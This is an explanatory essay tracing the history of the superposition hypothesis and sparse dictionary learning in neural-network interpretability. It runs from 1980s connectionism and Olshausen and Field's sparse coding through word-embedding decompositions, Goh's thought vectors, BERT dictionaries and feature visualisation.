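# Superposition and sparse dictionary learning: which came first, the concept or the instrument

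## Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders: the terms and the question

Superposition is the idea that a neural network can store more features of its input than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for separating overlapping components. Researchers now mostly apply it to neural networks using a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. Researchers use both the idea and the method in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network does from its internal workings. But the two have separate histories, and it is not obvious which drove the development of the other.

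### Activation vectors, neurons and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers, called the activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a layer of a small language model that produces a 512-entry activation vector for each token (a word or part of a word) the model reads.

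In many layers the network then applies a simple function to each entry separately. In this literature the function is usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Individual entries therefore have a special status in these layers, and researchers call them neurons. Other layers have no neurons in this sense. The standard example is a word embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that one could multiply all the embeddings by an invertible matrix and reverse this in the next layer's weights. Every entry would change, but the model's output would stay the same, so there is no point in asking what a single entry of an embedding means.

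"Feature" is the most loosely defined of the three terms. It means a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle, a dog's snout, or the fact that a text is in Korean. Elhage and colleagues tried three working definitions without committing to any. The definition they had in mind while writing was a property that a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition, which is awkward because the superposition hypothesis is a claim about how many features there are.

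A neuron that responds to one feature is called monosemantic, and one that responds to several is called polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a polysemantic neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, labelled 4e:55, that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation, in which an optimiser adjusts an image until the neuron fires strongly, produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. This is evidence against the neuron responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. Bricken and colleagues found a stranger mix in a language model, where one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

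Polysemantic neurons undermine the plan to understand a network by tracing its connections. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

### Two hypotheses, and an observation to keep apart from them

The linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to directions in the space of activation vectors. A direction is a fixed mixture of entries, such as a lot of neuron 3 and a little less of neuron 40. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The familiar evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".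 The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input, as a dog's snout is of the pixels. Only the last step, from the detected features to the activation vector, has to be linear.

A space of 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so it can represent up to 512 features without overlap. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which means some features must overlap. When a feature is active, the features it overlaps with then look slightly active too, an error called interference.

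Geometry keeps the interference lower than one might fear. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a classical lower limit on the largest overlap between any two of d directions in m dimensions. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the limit is √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))). It is 0.5 for three directions in a plane and about 0.04 for 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions. If features are also sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, two overlapping ones will seldom be active together, so the interference seldom does harm.

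Olah and colleagues thought they saw this in InceptionV1. One layer contains a neuron that appears to detect only cars. In the next layer, the car feature is spread across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This mixing presumably saves neurons, and a later layer can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same picture.

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one explanation for it. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. For example, if two features are stored along perpendicular directions, one per neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue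 that any definition of superposition should refer to feature directions, not neurons.

Bricken and colleagues describe how training can favour a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. In their example, a model has one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common features, never present together, each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. They also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still did not become cleanly interpretable.

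So the explanation could be wrong or incomplete even where the observation is solid. In November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact. The term's meaning also varies. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) applies it to any linear representation in which some pair of directions is not perpendicular, even if there are plenty of dimensions. Shi and colleagues also require that a single decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. The more common meaning, that there are more features than dimensions, is the one that matters for the history.

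### Three features in a plane

A case with three features and two dimensions, which Shi and colleagues also use, is small enough to work by hand. The three features have directions 120 degrees apart, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), so the dot product of any two is −0.5. To store the features, we multiply each direction by the strength of its feature and add the results. To read a feature back, we take the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction, then apply ReLU.

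| True strengths of the three features | Stored vector | Strengths read back |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the readout is exact at any strength. The raw dot products are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU sets the two negative ones, which are pure interference, to zero. When two features are active, the readout is too small or the weaker feature disappears from it. When all three are equally active, the stored vector is zero, as it is for an empty input, so no decoder could tell those two inputs apart.

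How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three features is present on one input in twenty, independently of the others, two or more occur together on roughly 0.7 per cent of inputs. If each is present half the time, two or more occur together on half of all inputs, and the scheme is useless. The ReLU matters as much as the sparsity. Shi and colleagues work through two on-or-off features that share a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions. The best purely linear readout accounts for only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while a ReLU readout approaches perfection as they become rarer.

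### Why sparsity lets a long list come back from a short one

Recovering three numbers from two requires further information, because there are more unknowns than equations. In the plane above, the three directions add up to zero, so raising all three features by the same amount doesn't change the stored vector. The vector (2, 0) could come from the strengths 2, 0, 0, or from 3, 1, 1, or from 12, 10, 10, or from infinitely many others. Only the first has a single nonzero entry, so someone who knows in advance that the features are sparse can rule out the rest.

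Compressed sensing is the mathematics of doing this at scale. *Compressed sensing when sparsity meets sampling* dates the field to 2006 and to the work of David Donoho and of Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, whose *Robust Uncertainty Principles* is one of its founding papers, though some of the ingredients were decades older. Checking every possible combination of nonzero entries is impractical for long lists. The usual substitute is to choose, from all the lists that fit the measurements, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This sum is called the L1 norm, and computers can minimise it efficiently. According to Candès and Wakin's *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling* (2008), the substitute works when the list is sparse enough and each measurement mixes many entries together instead of picking out a few. The number of measurements required then grows with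 the number of nonzero entries and only logarithmically with the length of the list. In their example, an image of about a million pixels with 25,000 nonzero coefficients is recovered perfectly from 96,000 measurements.

Recovery also depends on the method. In the third row of the table, ReLU lost the weaker feature, but choosing the candidate with the smallest sum among those with no negative entries gives the correct values, 2, 1, 0. The two numbers therefore contained information that the simple readout failed to recover.

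### Dictionary learning and the sparse autoencoder

Compressed sensing assumes that the directions are known. For a trained network they are not, so the directions and the strengths both have to come out of the data. This harder problem is sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists call sparse coding. Its object is to write every activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction of length one, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of direction i on this input. For any given x nearly all the fᵢ(x) should be zero. If superposition is real, the set of directions should also be overcomplete, with more directions than x has entries.

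A sparse autoencoder solves the problem approximately with a network of two layers. The encoder computes the strengths:

f(x) = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights and c a vector of learned offsets. The decoder is linear, and it rebuilds the activation vector from the strengths:

x̂ = b + D f(x)

The columns of the matrix D are the directions dᵢ. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activation vectors:

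‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, the same sum of absolute values as in compressed sensing, which pushes most strengths to zero. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. If λ is too high, almost nothing activates, and if it is too low, the autoencoder reconstructs x well but with dense combinations that mean little. The length of each dᵢ is fixed because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 directions on their 512-entry vectors.

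The loss does not depend on meaning or on what the rest of the network does with x. Each dᵢ is a learned feature, but it may not match a feature that the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines one version of this concern by comparing trained autoencoders with versions in which some of the weights stay frozen at random values.

### Four meanings of "first"

The concept is the superposition hypothesis, and the instrument is dictionary learning. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) puts the concept first, saying that an exploration of superposition led to sparse autoencoders, and uses this as evidence that a new theoretical perspective can be useful in practice. *Zoom In* opens with an example of the opposite order, in which the microscope came first and cell biology followed. Anyone deciding whether to put effort into hypotheses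 or tools would want to know which order fits this case, but the answer depends a good deal on what "first" means.

"Came first" can mean "was invented first". Bruno Olshausen and David Field published their sparse coding work in neuroscience in 1996, while the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that Elhage and colleagues know of dates from 2016. By those dates, the instrument came first by twenty years. But Olah (2023), in the note *Distributed Representations*, discusses a coding scheme that Thorpe described in 1989, in which four neurons, each on or off, represent sixteen coloured shapes. Olah counts this scheme as superposition in its most extreme form. If it is the same idea, the concept came first.

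In a second sense, "first" refers to the first use of sparse dictionary learning on the representations inside neural networks, rather than on photographs or recordings. According to *Word Equations* (2020), Faruqui and colleagues used sparse coding in 2015 to turn dense word embeddings into sparse vectors that people could interpret more easily. Using sparse coding this way doesn't require a view about superposition.

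Another relevant date is when someone chose the instrument because of the concept. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the embedding of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses, in "linear superposition". They used sparse coding to recover approximations to those senses.

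Last, "first" can mean the first to change what researchers did. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a May 2024 report on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, credits the toy models of 2022 with prompting the effort to apply dictionary learning to superposition. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, opens by giving the same motive. These are participants' accounts of their own field, and a stated motive is weaker evidence than an observed change in what they did.

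The answers can differ without contradiction. The instrument might be older even if the concept prompted the work, or the reverse. A method can exist for years before anyone has a reason to apply it to a network, and a hypothesis can circulate for years without changing anyone's work.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Olshausen and Field publish their work on sparse coding |
| 2006 | Donoho, and Candès, Romberg and Tao, found compressed sensing |
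| 2015 | Faruqui and colleagues apply sparse coding to word embeddings |
| January 2016 | Arora and colleagues recover word senses from superposition by sparse coding |
| March 2020 | Olah and colleagues describe superposition in InceptionV1 |
| September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues publish *Toy Models of Superposition* |
| Late 2022 | Conjecture publishes its interim report on sparse autoencoders |
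| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues publish *Towards Monosemanticity* |
| May 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* extends the method to Claude 3 Sonnet |
| February 2026 | *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares the method with random baselines |

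## The published record before 2022: an old idea, an old method and their first joint use

The superposition hypothesis combines several older ideas: a single unit can help represent many things, representations can be added together and still be separated, and this works best when few of the things are present at once. Researchers had published all of these ideas by 1990, but not as a single claim or as a claim about what training does to a network. Dictionary learning dates from 1996, and for nearly two decades its users mostly applied it to photographs and other raw data.

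### The idea before 1996

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's chapter *Distributed Representations* (1986) starts with the simplest scheme, a local representation, which gives each entity its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern over many units, and each unit belongs to many patterns. According to the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations*, people often see distributed representation as the defining feature of connectionism, the school that models the mind with neural networks. Connectionists therefore expected a single unit to have no meaning of its own long before this became a problem for interpretability.

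Hinton and colleagues also state that coarse coding only works if features are sparse. In coarse coding, each unit responds to a feature anywhere in a wide zone, and the combination of active units shows where the feature is. A few broadly tuned units can then be as accurate as many narrow ones. But when many features are present, most units are active and the pattern no longer identifies any of them. This account comes close to the later superposition hypothesis, although it does not describe features as directions that add up.

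Simon Thorpe's 1989 code represents more items than it has neurons, using four on-or-off neurons for sixteen coloured shapes. It uses every available pattern, so it can represent only one object at a time. If one shape has the pattern 1000 and another has 0100, showing both at once would give 1100, which is already the code for a third shape. The superposition hypothesis, by contrast, allows several features at once, with some interference.

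Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations, published in 1990, store a structure as a sum. For a sentence in which Mary is the subject and John the object, the method multiplies every entry of the vector for "Mary" by every entry of the vector for "subject", does the same for "John" and "object", and adds the two arrays. If the vectors for the roles are linearly independent, each name can be recovered exactly. Smolensky also noted that the scheme saturates gracefully as the structures grow, which is a form of interference. The algebra is very close to that of superposition, but Smolensky was designing a way for networks to hold symbolic structures and did not claim that training would lead a network to overlap its features to save space.

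The word "superposition" was also in use at the time. Tim van Gelder's doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation*, concludes that the essence of distribution is "semantic superposition", in which the same resources represent several contents. The bibliography of his 1990 paper, *Why Distributed Representation is Inherently Non-Symbolic*, lists a further overview of the concept as forthcoming. *Superpositional connectionism* (1993), a philosophical reply, defends superposition as the distinctive part of the connectionist approach. This sense of the word doesn't depend on how many features there are relative to neurons. Two perpendicular features spread over two neurons by a 45-degree rotation are superposed in van Gelder's sense, even though they don't overlap.

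Work on memory came closer to the question of capacity. Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, examined when sparse coding lets an associative memory store more patterns. Their subject was how many patterns the connections can store, not how many features one activation vector can carry.

Neuroscientists say that neurons that respond to several things have "mixed selectivity". The essay *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* traces such observations back to perhaps 1998 and treats them as the same discovery as polysemantic neurons. The observations are similar, but the best-known explanation of mixed selectivity is the reverse of superposition, which packs many features into few dimensions. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued that neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys mix a few task variables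 nonlinearly, which spreads the activity over many dimensions and lets a simple readout extract many different answers.

### Tools for making representations

Bruno Olshausen and David Field's 1996 model learned to reconstruct patches of natural photographs from a few active components. The components it learned resembled the edge-like patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Their 1997 paper dealt with the overcomplete case, in which there are more components than input dimensions. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* suggests that this paper may be the earliest source for the idea that neural systems use superposition.

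The 1997 paper uses the same equation, x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ, but there x is the image and the strengths fᵢ are the activity of the neurons. Each feature has its own neuron, and there are more neurons than inputs. Under the superposition hypothesis, x is the activity of the neurons, and no single neuron carries any of the fᵢ. So the paper contains the mathematics of superposition, but with the neurons on the other side of the equation. Getting from one to the other required treating a network's own activation vectors as data to decompose.

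In 2006 Michal Aharon and colleagues published K-SVD, an efficient general-purpose algorithm that alternates between two steps. First, it holds the directions fixed and finds a sparse set of strengths for each data vector. Then it updates the directions one at a time. For each direction, it takes the data vectors that use it, subtracts what the other directions explain, and refits the direction and its strengths to what is left. Work on compressed sensing from the same year showed when sparse strengths can be recovered.

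The sparse autoencoder came out of deep learning. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) credits it to Andrew Ng's lecture material, which other papers date to 2011. The method is probably older, since Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues published a sparse encoder and decoder in 2006. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) describes Ng's version as adding a penalty whenever a hidden unit's average activation departs from a low target. The average can be low even if no single input has a sparse code, because a unit that is half on for each of four inputs has the same average as one that is fully on for two of them and off for the rest. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey avoided this problem in 2013 by keeping only the k largest activations for each input and setting the others to zero.

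This work aimed to learn features from unlabelled data. In a university lecture, Larochelle (2012) taught both autoencoders and sparse coding as ways to "automatically extract meaningful features for your data". In the same year, Quoc Le and colleagues trained a nine-layer sparse autoencoder with a billion connections on ten million unlabelled images and found a neuron that detected faces. The autoencoder was the network under study, and nobody had attached it to another network to find out what that network represented.

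### Faruqui and colleagues: sparse coding as a source of better features

Researchers in natural language processing applied sparse coding to a trained model's vectors for practical reasons. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe produce word embeddings from large amounts of text. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) wanted vectors more like the features that linguists and engineers wrote by hand, such as a yes-or-no entry for whether a word names an animal. They took the term "overcomplete" from Olshausen and Field, and used sparse coding with an L1 penalty to turn 300-entry GloVe vectors into 3,000-entry vectors that were 91 per cent zeros.

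They judged the result mainly by its usefulness. The sparse vectors scored 4.2 points higher on average than the originals across four kinds of embedding and seven tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence. They also ran a word intrusion test, in which a judge sees five words, the four that score highest on one entry of the vectors and an intruder that scores low on it, and has to pick the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Three judges averaged 57 per cent on the original vectors and 71 per cent on the sparse ones.

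Faruqui and colleagues argued for sparsity because it had helped elsewhere, and offered no theory of why a dense vector should be a sum of sparse parts. Much of the later use of their work was practical too. *Arabic Named Entity Recognition using Word Representations* (2018) used their vectors as features for finding names in Arabic text. *Word Equations* used their method as a baseline for a variant that describes each word by other words and grammatical labels. In that variant, "carbon" is 0.79 "nitrogen" minus 0.38 "capitalization" plus 0.3 "fossil", and several smaller terms.

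### Arora and colleagues: an ambiguous word as a sum of its senses

An embedding method gives "tie" a single vector, whether the word means a garment, a drawn match or a physical act. Arora and colleagues, who name the 2015 paper as an inspiration, asked how this vector relates to the ones that the separate senses would have had. Suppose someone went through the whole corpus, relabelled each "tie" as tie1, tie2 and so on, and trained a vector for each. Their Linearity Assertion is that the ordinary vector is roughly a weighted sum of these, with no negative weights:

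v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie1) + α₂ v(tie2) + α₃ v(tie3) + …

This is surprising, because the methods that produce the vectors are highly nonlinear. The proof relies on a simplified model of how text comes about. Every short window of text has a topic, which is a vector c drawn from a Gaussian distribution in the same space as the words. Each word w then appears in the window with a probability proportional to exp(c · v(w)), which favours words that point the same way as the topic. From this they derive that a word's vector is approximately

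v(w) ≈ A × (the average word vector in windows that contain w)

where A is a matrix that is the same for every word.

The assertion follows from how averages work. The windows containing "tie" can be grouped by sense, so their overall average is the sum of the averages for each sense, weighted by how often each sense occurs. Multiplying by A preserves weighted sums, so if 60 per cent of the occurrences concern clothing and 40 per cent concern drawn matches, the vector for "tie" should be about 0.6 times the clothing vector plus 0.4 times the match vector.

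In this argument, the vector for a word with two senses is mixed because it comes from averaging over a corpus, so the mixing would occur even in a space of a million dimensions. The later hypothesis uses the same name and formula but explains the sum as a way to use fewer dimensions.

Knowing that a vector is a sum doesn't reveal the parts, since there are infinitely many ways to split it. Arora and colleagues got around this by using the whole vocabulary at once. The clothing sense of "tie" ought to share a direction with "shoe" and "jacket". They looked for a set of m directions Aⱼ, which they called atoms of discourse, that minimises

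Σ_w ‖v(w) − Σⱼ α(w,j) Aⱼ‖²

while allowing each word at most k nonzero weights. With far fewer atoms than words, each atom has to serve many words. They ran K-SVD on 300-dimensional vectors trained on three billion tokens of Wikipedia, with k = 5 and about 2,000 atoms, which is nearly seven directions for every dimension.

They chose both numbers by experiment. Runs from different random starting points found largely the same atoms, and merging the results and removing duplicates again gave about 2,000. Raising k above five often added atoms with weights too small to distinguish from noise. They discarded about 100 atoms that seemed meaningless. For "tie", the five atoms correspond to clothing, league seasons, goalless matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The last is a mistake, which they say is common for the final atom or two.

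The evidence that the vectors add is stronger than the evidence that sparse coding finds the right parts, because the researchers could test the sum on cases with a known answer. They took random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout the corpus, and trained a vector for the invented word. With ten pairs, the GloVe vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the predicted sums, where 1 means the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 per cent of the vocabulary, the similarity was still 0.77. In a separate test, the text model predicted the vectors of held-out words from their surroundings with a similarity of 0.94 to 0.96. Without the matrix A, the similarity was about 0.58.

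They also tested real ambiguous words, building a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in the lexical database WordNet. The cosine similarity between a word's vector and the nearest combination of its sense vectors was 0.72 to 0.76, compared with an expected value of about 0.1 for three random directions in 300 dimensions. This is weaker evidence than the test with invented words, because a definition consists of related words, whose vectors would lie near the word's own vector even if the Linearity Assertion were false.

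To test the recovered senses, they devised a "police lineup". The algorithm was given one of 200 ambiguous words and twenty candidate senses, each described by eight related words, and had to pick out the word's true senses. When it chose four, 65 per cent of its choices were correct and it found 75 per cent of the true senses. Graduate students who were non-native speakers with seven to ten years of English use did about as well. The score doesn't measure the atoms alone, because the scoring formula also used the original word vector. It was included because 2,000 atoms are too coarse to separate all the senses in a dictionary.

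Some of this is later than the January 2016 preprint. The tests in the version published in 2018 use a way of averaging sentences that the same group published in 2017. The 2,000 atoms, the five atoms per word and the comparison with non-native speakers were already in the earlier version, according to *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017), which applied the method to building WordNets automatically. *xSense* (2018) combined the atoms with a sparse autoencoder to generate a definition for each sense of a word.

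### Goh: the argument about capacity, applied to hidden layers

Goh (2016), in *Decoding The Thought Vector*, studied activations inside deep networks rather than tables of word vectors. A "thought vector" here is the activation vector at a network's narrowest point, between an encoder that compresses the input and a decoder that produces the output. People had noticed that some directions in this space have meanings. For example, adding the average thought vector of smiling faces to another face's vector makes the decoder draw that face with a smile. Under the heading "Ideas in Sparse Superposition", Goh conjectured that the whole vector is a sum of such directions.

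Goh then argued that a vector can store far more atoms than it has entries if only a few are active at a time. This argument about capacity is missing from the work on word senses. Goh compared the idea to a tagging system in which each picture has a few tags from a very long list. Later researchers would test the same hypothesis, but with the word "feature" for the atoms. Goh chose dictionary learning because it should recover the atoms if thought vectors have this structure.

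Goh ran K-SVD on a network that generates faces and on NeuralTalk2, which captions photographs. The face atoms included head angle, lighting and facial hair, and adding one to an existing vector changed the picture accordingly. The caption atoms helped explain errors. For example, the caption for a photograph of Lego figures by a keyboard left out the figures. The decomposition contained atoms for keyboards and skateboarders, so the encoder had represented figures of some sort and the decoder had lost the information. This was already interpretability in the current sense, but it was a blog post based on chosen examples and did not measure how often an atom had a clear meaning.

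Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, built on both Arora and Goh and added a measure of interpretability. They took the 500-entry vectors from a network that reconstructs sentences and decomposed them into 2,000 atoms, using the same K-SVD package as Goh. For each entry, they took the ten sentences with the highest values and scored how similar their meanings were, with scores nearer zero being better. For image captions, the atoms improved the score from −3.00 to −2.86, while random pairs of sentences scored −3.12. For lines of film dialogue, the atoms gave no improvement, scoring −1.88 against −1.85 for the original vectors. A network trained from the start to produce sparse vectors did better on the dialogue, at −1.76. These results gave researchers who wanted interpretable sentence vectors good reason to build sparsity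 into the network instead of decomposing a finished one.

### A sparse autoencoder for word vectors

Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on another model's vectors in 2017, six years before *Towards Monosemanticity*. The autoencoder expanded 300-entry word vectors to 1,000 hidden units, with an activation function like ReLU but capped at 1. Their argument for this approach came from psychology and did not involve superposition. People who list a thing's properties name a few that it has and seldom any that it lacks, so an interpretable vector should be sparse and non-negative.

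Crowd workers judged 300 randomly chosen entries per condition in the word intrusion test and found the following percentages of intruders.

| Starting vectors | Unchanged | Sparse coding as in Faruqui and colleagues | Sparse autoencoder of Subramanian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23 | 28 | 68 |
| word2vec | 26 | 42 | 75 |

The scores for sparse coding are far below the 71 per cent that the 2015 paper reported for its own method. The 2015 test used the entries with the highest variance, whereas the later test sampled entries at random and shortened the sparse vectors to 1,000 entries. The comparison also favours the autoencoder, because its designers tuned it for coherent groups of words but ran the older method with its published settings. The size of the gap between the two methods is therefore uncertain, though a difference of more than thirty points is hard to explain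 by tuning alone.

The autoencoder's codes were not very sparse. The target average activation was 0.15, which would allow about 150 of the 1,000 units to be fully on for a typical word, whereas Arora used five atoms out of 2,000. Subramanian and colleagues also tried the plain L1 penalty that later became standard for language models. It gave less coherent units at the same reconstruction error, and they dropped it. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* later applied their method to medical vocabulary.

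### Olshausen's group and the first transformer dictionary

Olshausen co-wrote the next two papers. In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) decomposed 300-entry word vectors into 1,000 non-negative "factors" to see what the vectors contained. They could identify a meaning for more than 90 per cent of the factors. "Apple" split into factors for technology, fruit, dessert and organism. "King" included a factor for bedding when the vectors came from a crawl of the web, where king-size beds are often mentioned, but not when they came from Wikipedia. They also edited vectors by adding factors to them. Adding four times the "female" factor to "king" gave a vector nearest to "queen", and "hospital" plus four times "vehicle" gave "ambulance". Requiring answers to analogy questions to have the right factors raised GloVe's accuracy from 72.7 to 78.0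 per cent.

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied the same approach to BERT, a language model with twelve layers and 768-entry activation vectors. Like current language models, BERT is a type of network called a transformer. The team was dissatisfied with probes, small classifiers trained to find a chosen property in a network's vectors, because a probe can only confirm something the researcher has already thought of, while a dictionary might reveal something unexpected. They hypothesized that each vector is a sparse "linear superposition" of factors. Because each transformer layer adds its output to its input, they expected the same factors to persist from layer to layer, so they learned one dictionary for all twelve.

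One factor picks out "left" as a verb, as in "he left the building". At the input it responds to all uses of the word alike, but by layer 4 it separates the verb from the rest almost completely. A classifier using only the strength of this factor had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5, against 96.3 for a version of BERT fine-tuned for the task. Another factor responds to a pattern that researchers would probably not have thought to write a probe for, measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples fitted this pattern at layer 4 or 6, but 64.5 per cent did at layer 8 and 95.5 per cent at layer 10.

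They checked some of their interpretations by editing the text. A factor for strings of adjectives had a strength of 9.5 on a phrase from a music review, 8.2 when negative adjectives replaced the positive ones, 5.3 with most of the adjectives masked and 0 on an unrelated sentence. This supports the description of what activates the factor, but it doesn't show that BERT uses the factor, because they never changed a factor inside the network and checked the effect on the output.

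### Priority, influence and the programme that did not follow

Researchers were applying sparse dictionary learning to a trained model's vectors by June 2015, and had combined it with a claim about superposition by January 2016. A version using a sparse autoencoder followed in November 2017, and a version applied to a transformer in March 2021, eighteen months before *Toy Models of Superposition*.

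The dates don't show who learned from whom, but reference lists help a little. They connect Olshausen and Field to Faruqui, Faruqui to Arora, and Arora to Goh. Zhang and colleagues and Yun and colleagues cite Faruqui and Arora but not Goh, so the researchers with the most advanced use of the method don't cite the clearest statement of why it should work. They may have read it anyway, and a citation can be just a courtesy. Dates also can't establish whether the researchers of 2022 built on any of this work.

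The idea and the method were both available by 2016, and Goh had combined them, but no research programme began then. A lack of computing power doesn't explain this, since Yun and colleagues trained their dictionary in about two days on a single consumer graphics card.

Disappointing results may partly explain why no research programme started. The sentence vectors of Trifonov and colleagues improved slightly on one dataset and not at all on the other. But the results on word vectors and BERT were good. The BERT paper also came late, which left only a year and a half for a programme to start.

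The aims of the work explain more. Faruqui chose the penalty and the vector length by performance on a word similarity task. Subramanian and colleagues found that 2,000 or more hidden units made the vectors more interpretable but much worse as input to other systems, and stayed with 1,000. Someone who wanted to know what the original model represents would have had no reason to give up interpretability for performance in other systems. Most people who took up the methods wanted better word senses, definitions or features for a classifier, and could stop once they had them. Yun and colleagues wanted to understand the network, but they offered their dictionary as a visualisation tool to supplement probes. They treat the lack of clear meaning in the individual entries of BERT's vectors as a reason to plot something else. In vision research of the same period, by contrast, polysemantic neurons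 were an obstacle to the whole project.

There was also no theory of when a network would store features this way. Arora had explained the sum for word vectors by averaging over a corpus, but that proof doesn't carry over to a hidden layer. Three years later, Zhang and colleagues still called why word factors combine linearly a fundamental open question. Goh ended by asking whether the structure comes from the data or the architecture, whether it exists at every layer or only at the bottleneck, and whether sparse coding is the true model or just an approximation. Running K-SVD on a network whose real features were unknown could not settle these questions.

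## Observation of single neurons: how the anomaly was found

Vision researchers took a different route to superposition than the people who decomposed word vectors. They wanted to know what each neuron in an image classifier detects, but they could find no single answer for some neurons.

### Two ways to read a neuron

The simpler method uses dataset examples. A researcher runs a large set of images through the network, records how strongly one neuron fires on each, and looks at the top few for something in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write this as finding the images x in a held-out set that maximise

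⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

where φ(x) is the activation vector and eᵢ is the direction that picks out neuron i. The method works for any other direction too, by putting it in place of eᵢ.

The weakness of dataset examples is that the top images share many things. A neuron that fires on photographs of dogs might detect snouts, fur or lawns. Feature visualisation gets around this by building an image from scratch. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the core idea in 2009. The procedure starts from random noise and calculates, for every pixel, how a small change would affect the neuron's activation. It then nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the goal as the image x that maximises

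Φ(x) − R(x)

where Φ(x) is the neuron's activation and R(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural.

Without the penalty, the result is mostly high-frequency noise that excites the neuron but doesn't look like anything. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, describes three kinds of remedy. One penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only robust patterns survive. A third restricts the search to images that resemble real data, using a second model trained on such data. The third gives the most realistic pictures, but it can be hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model.

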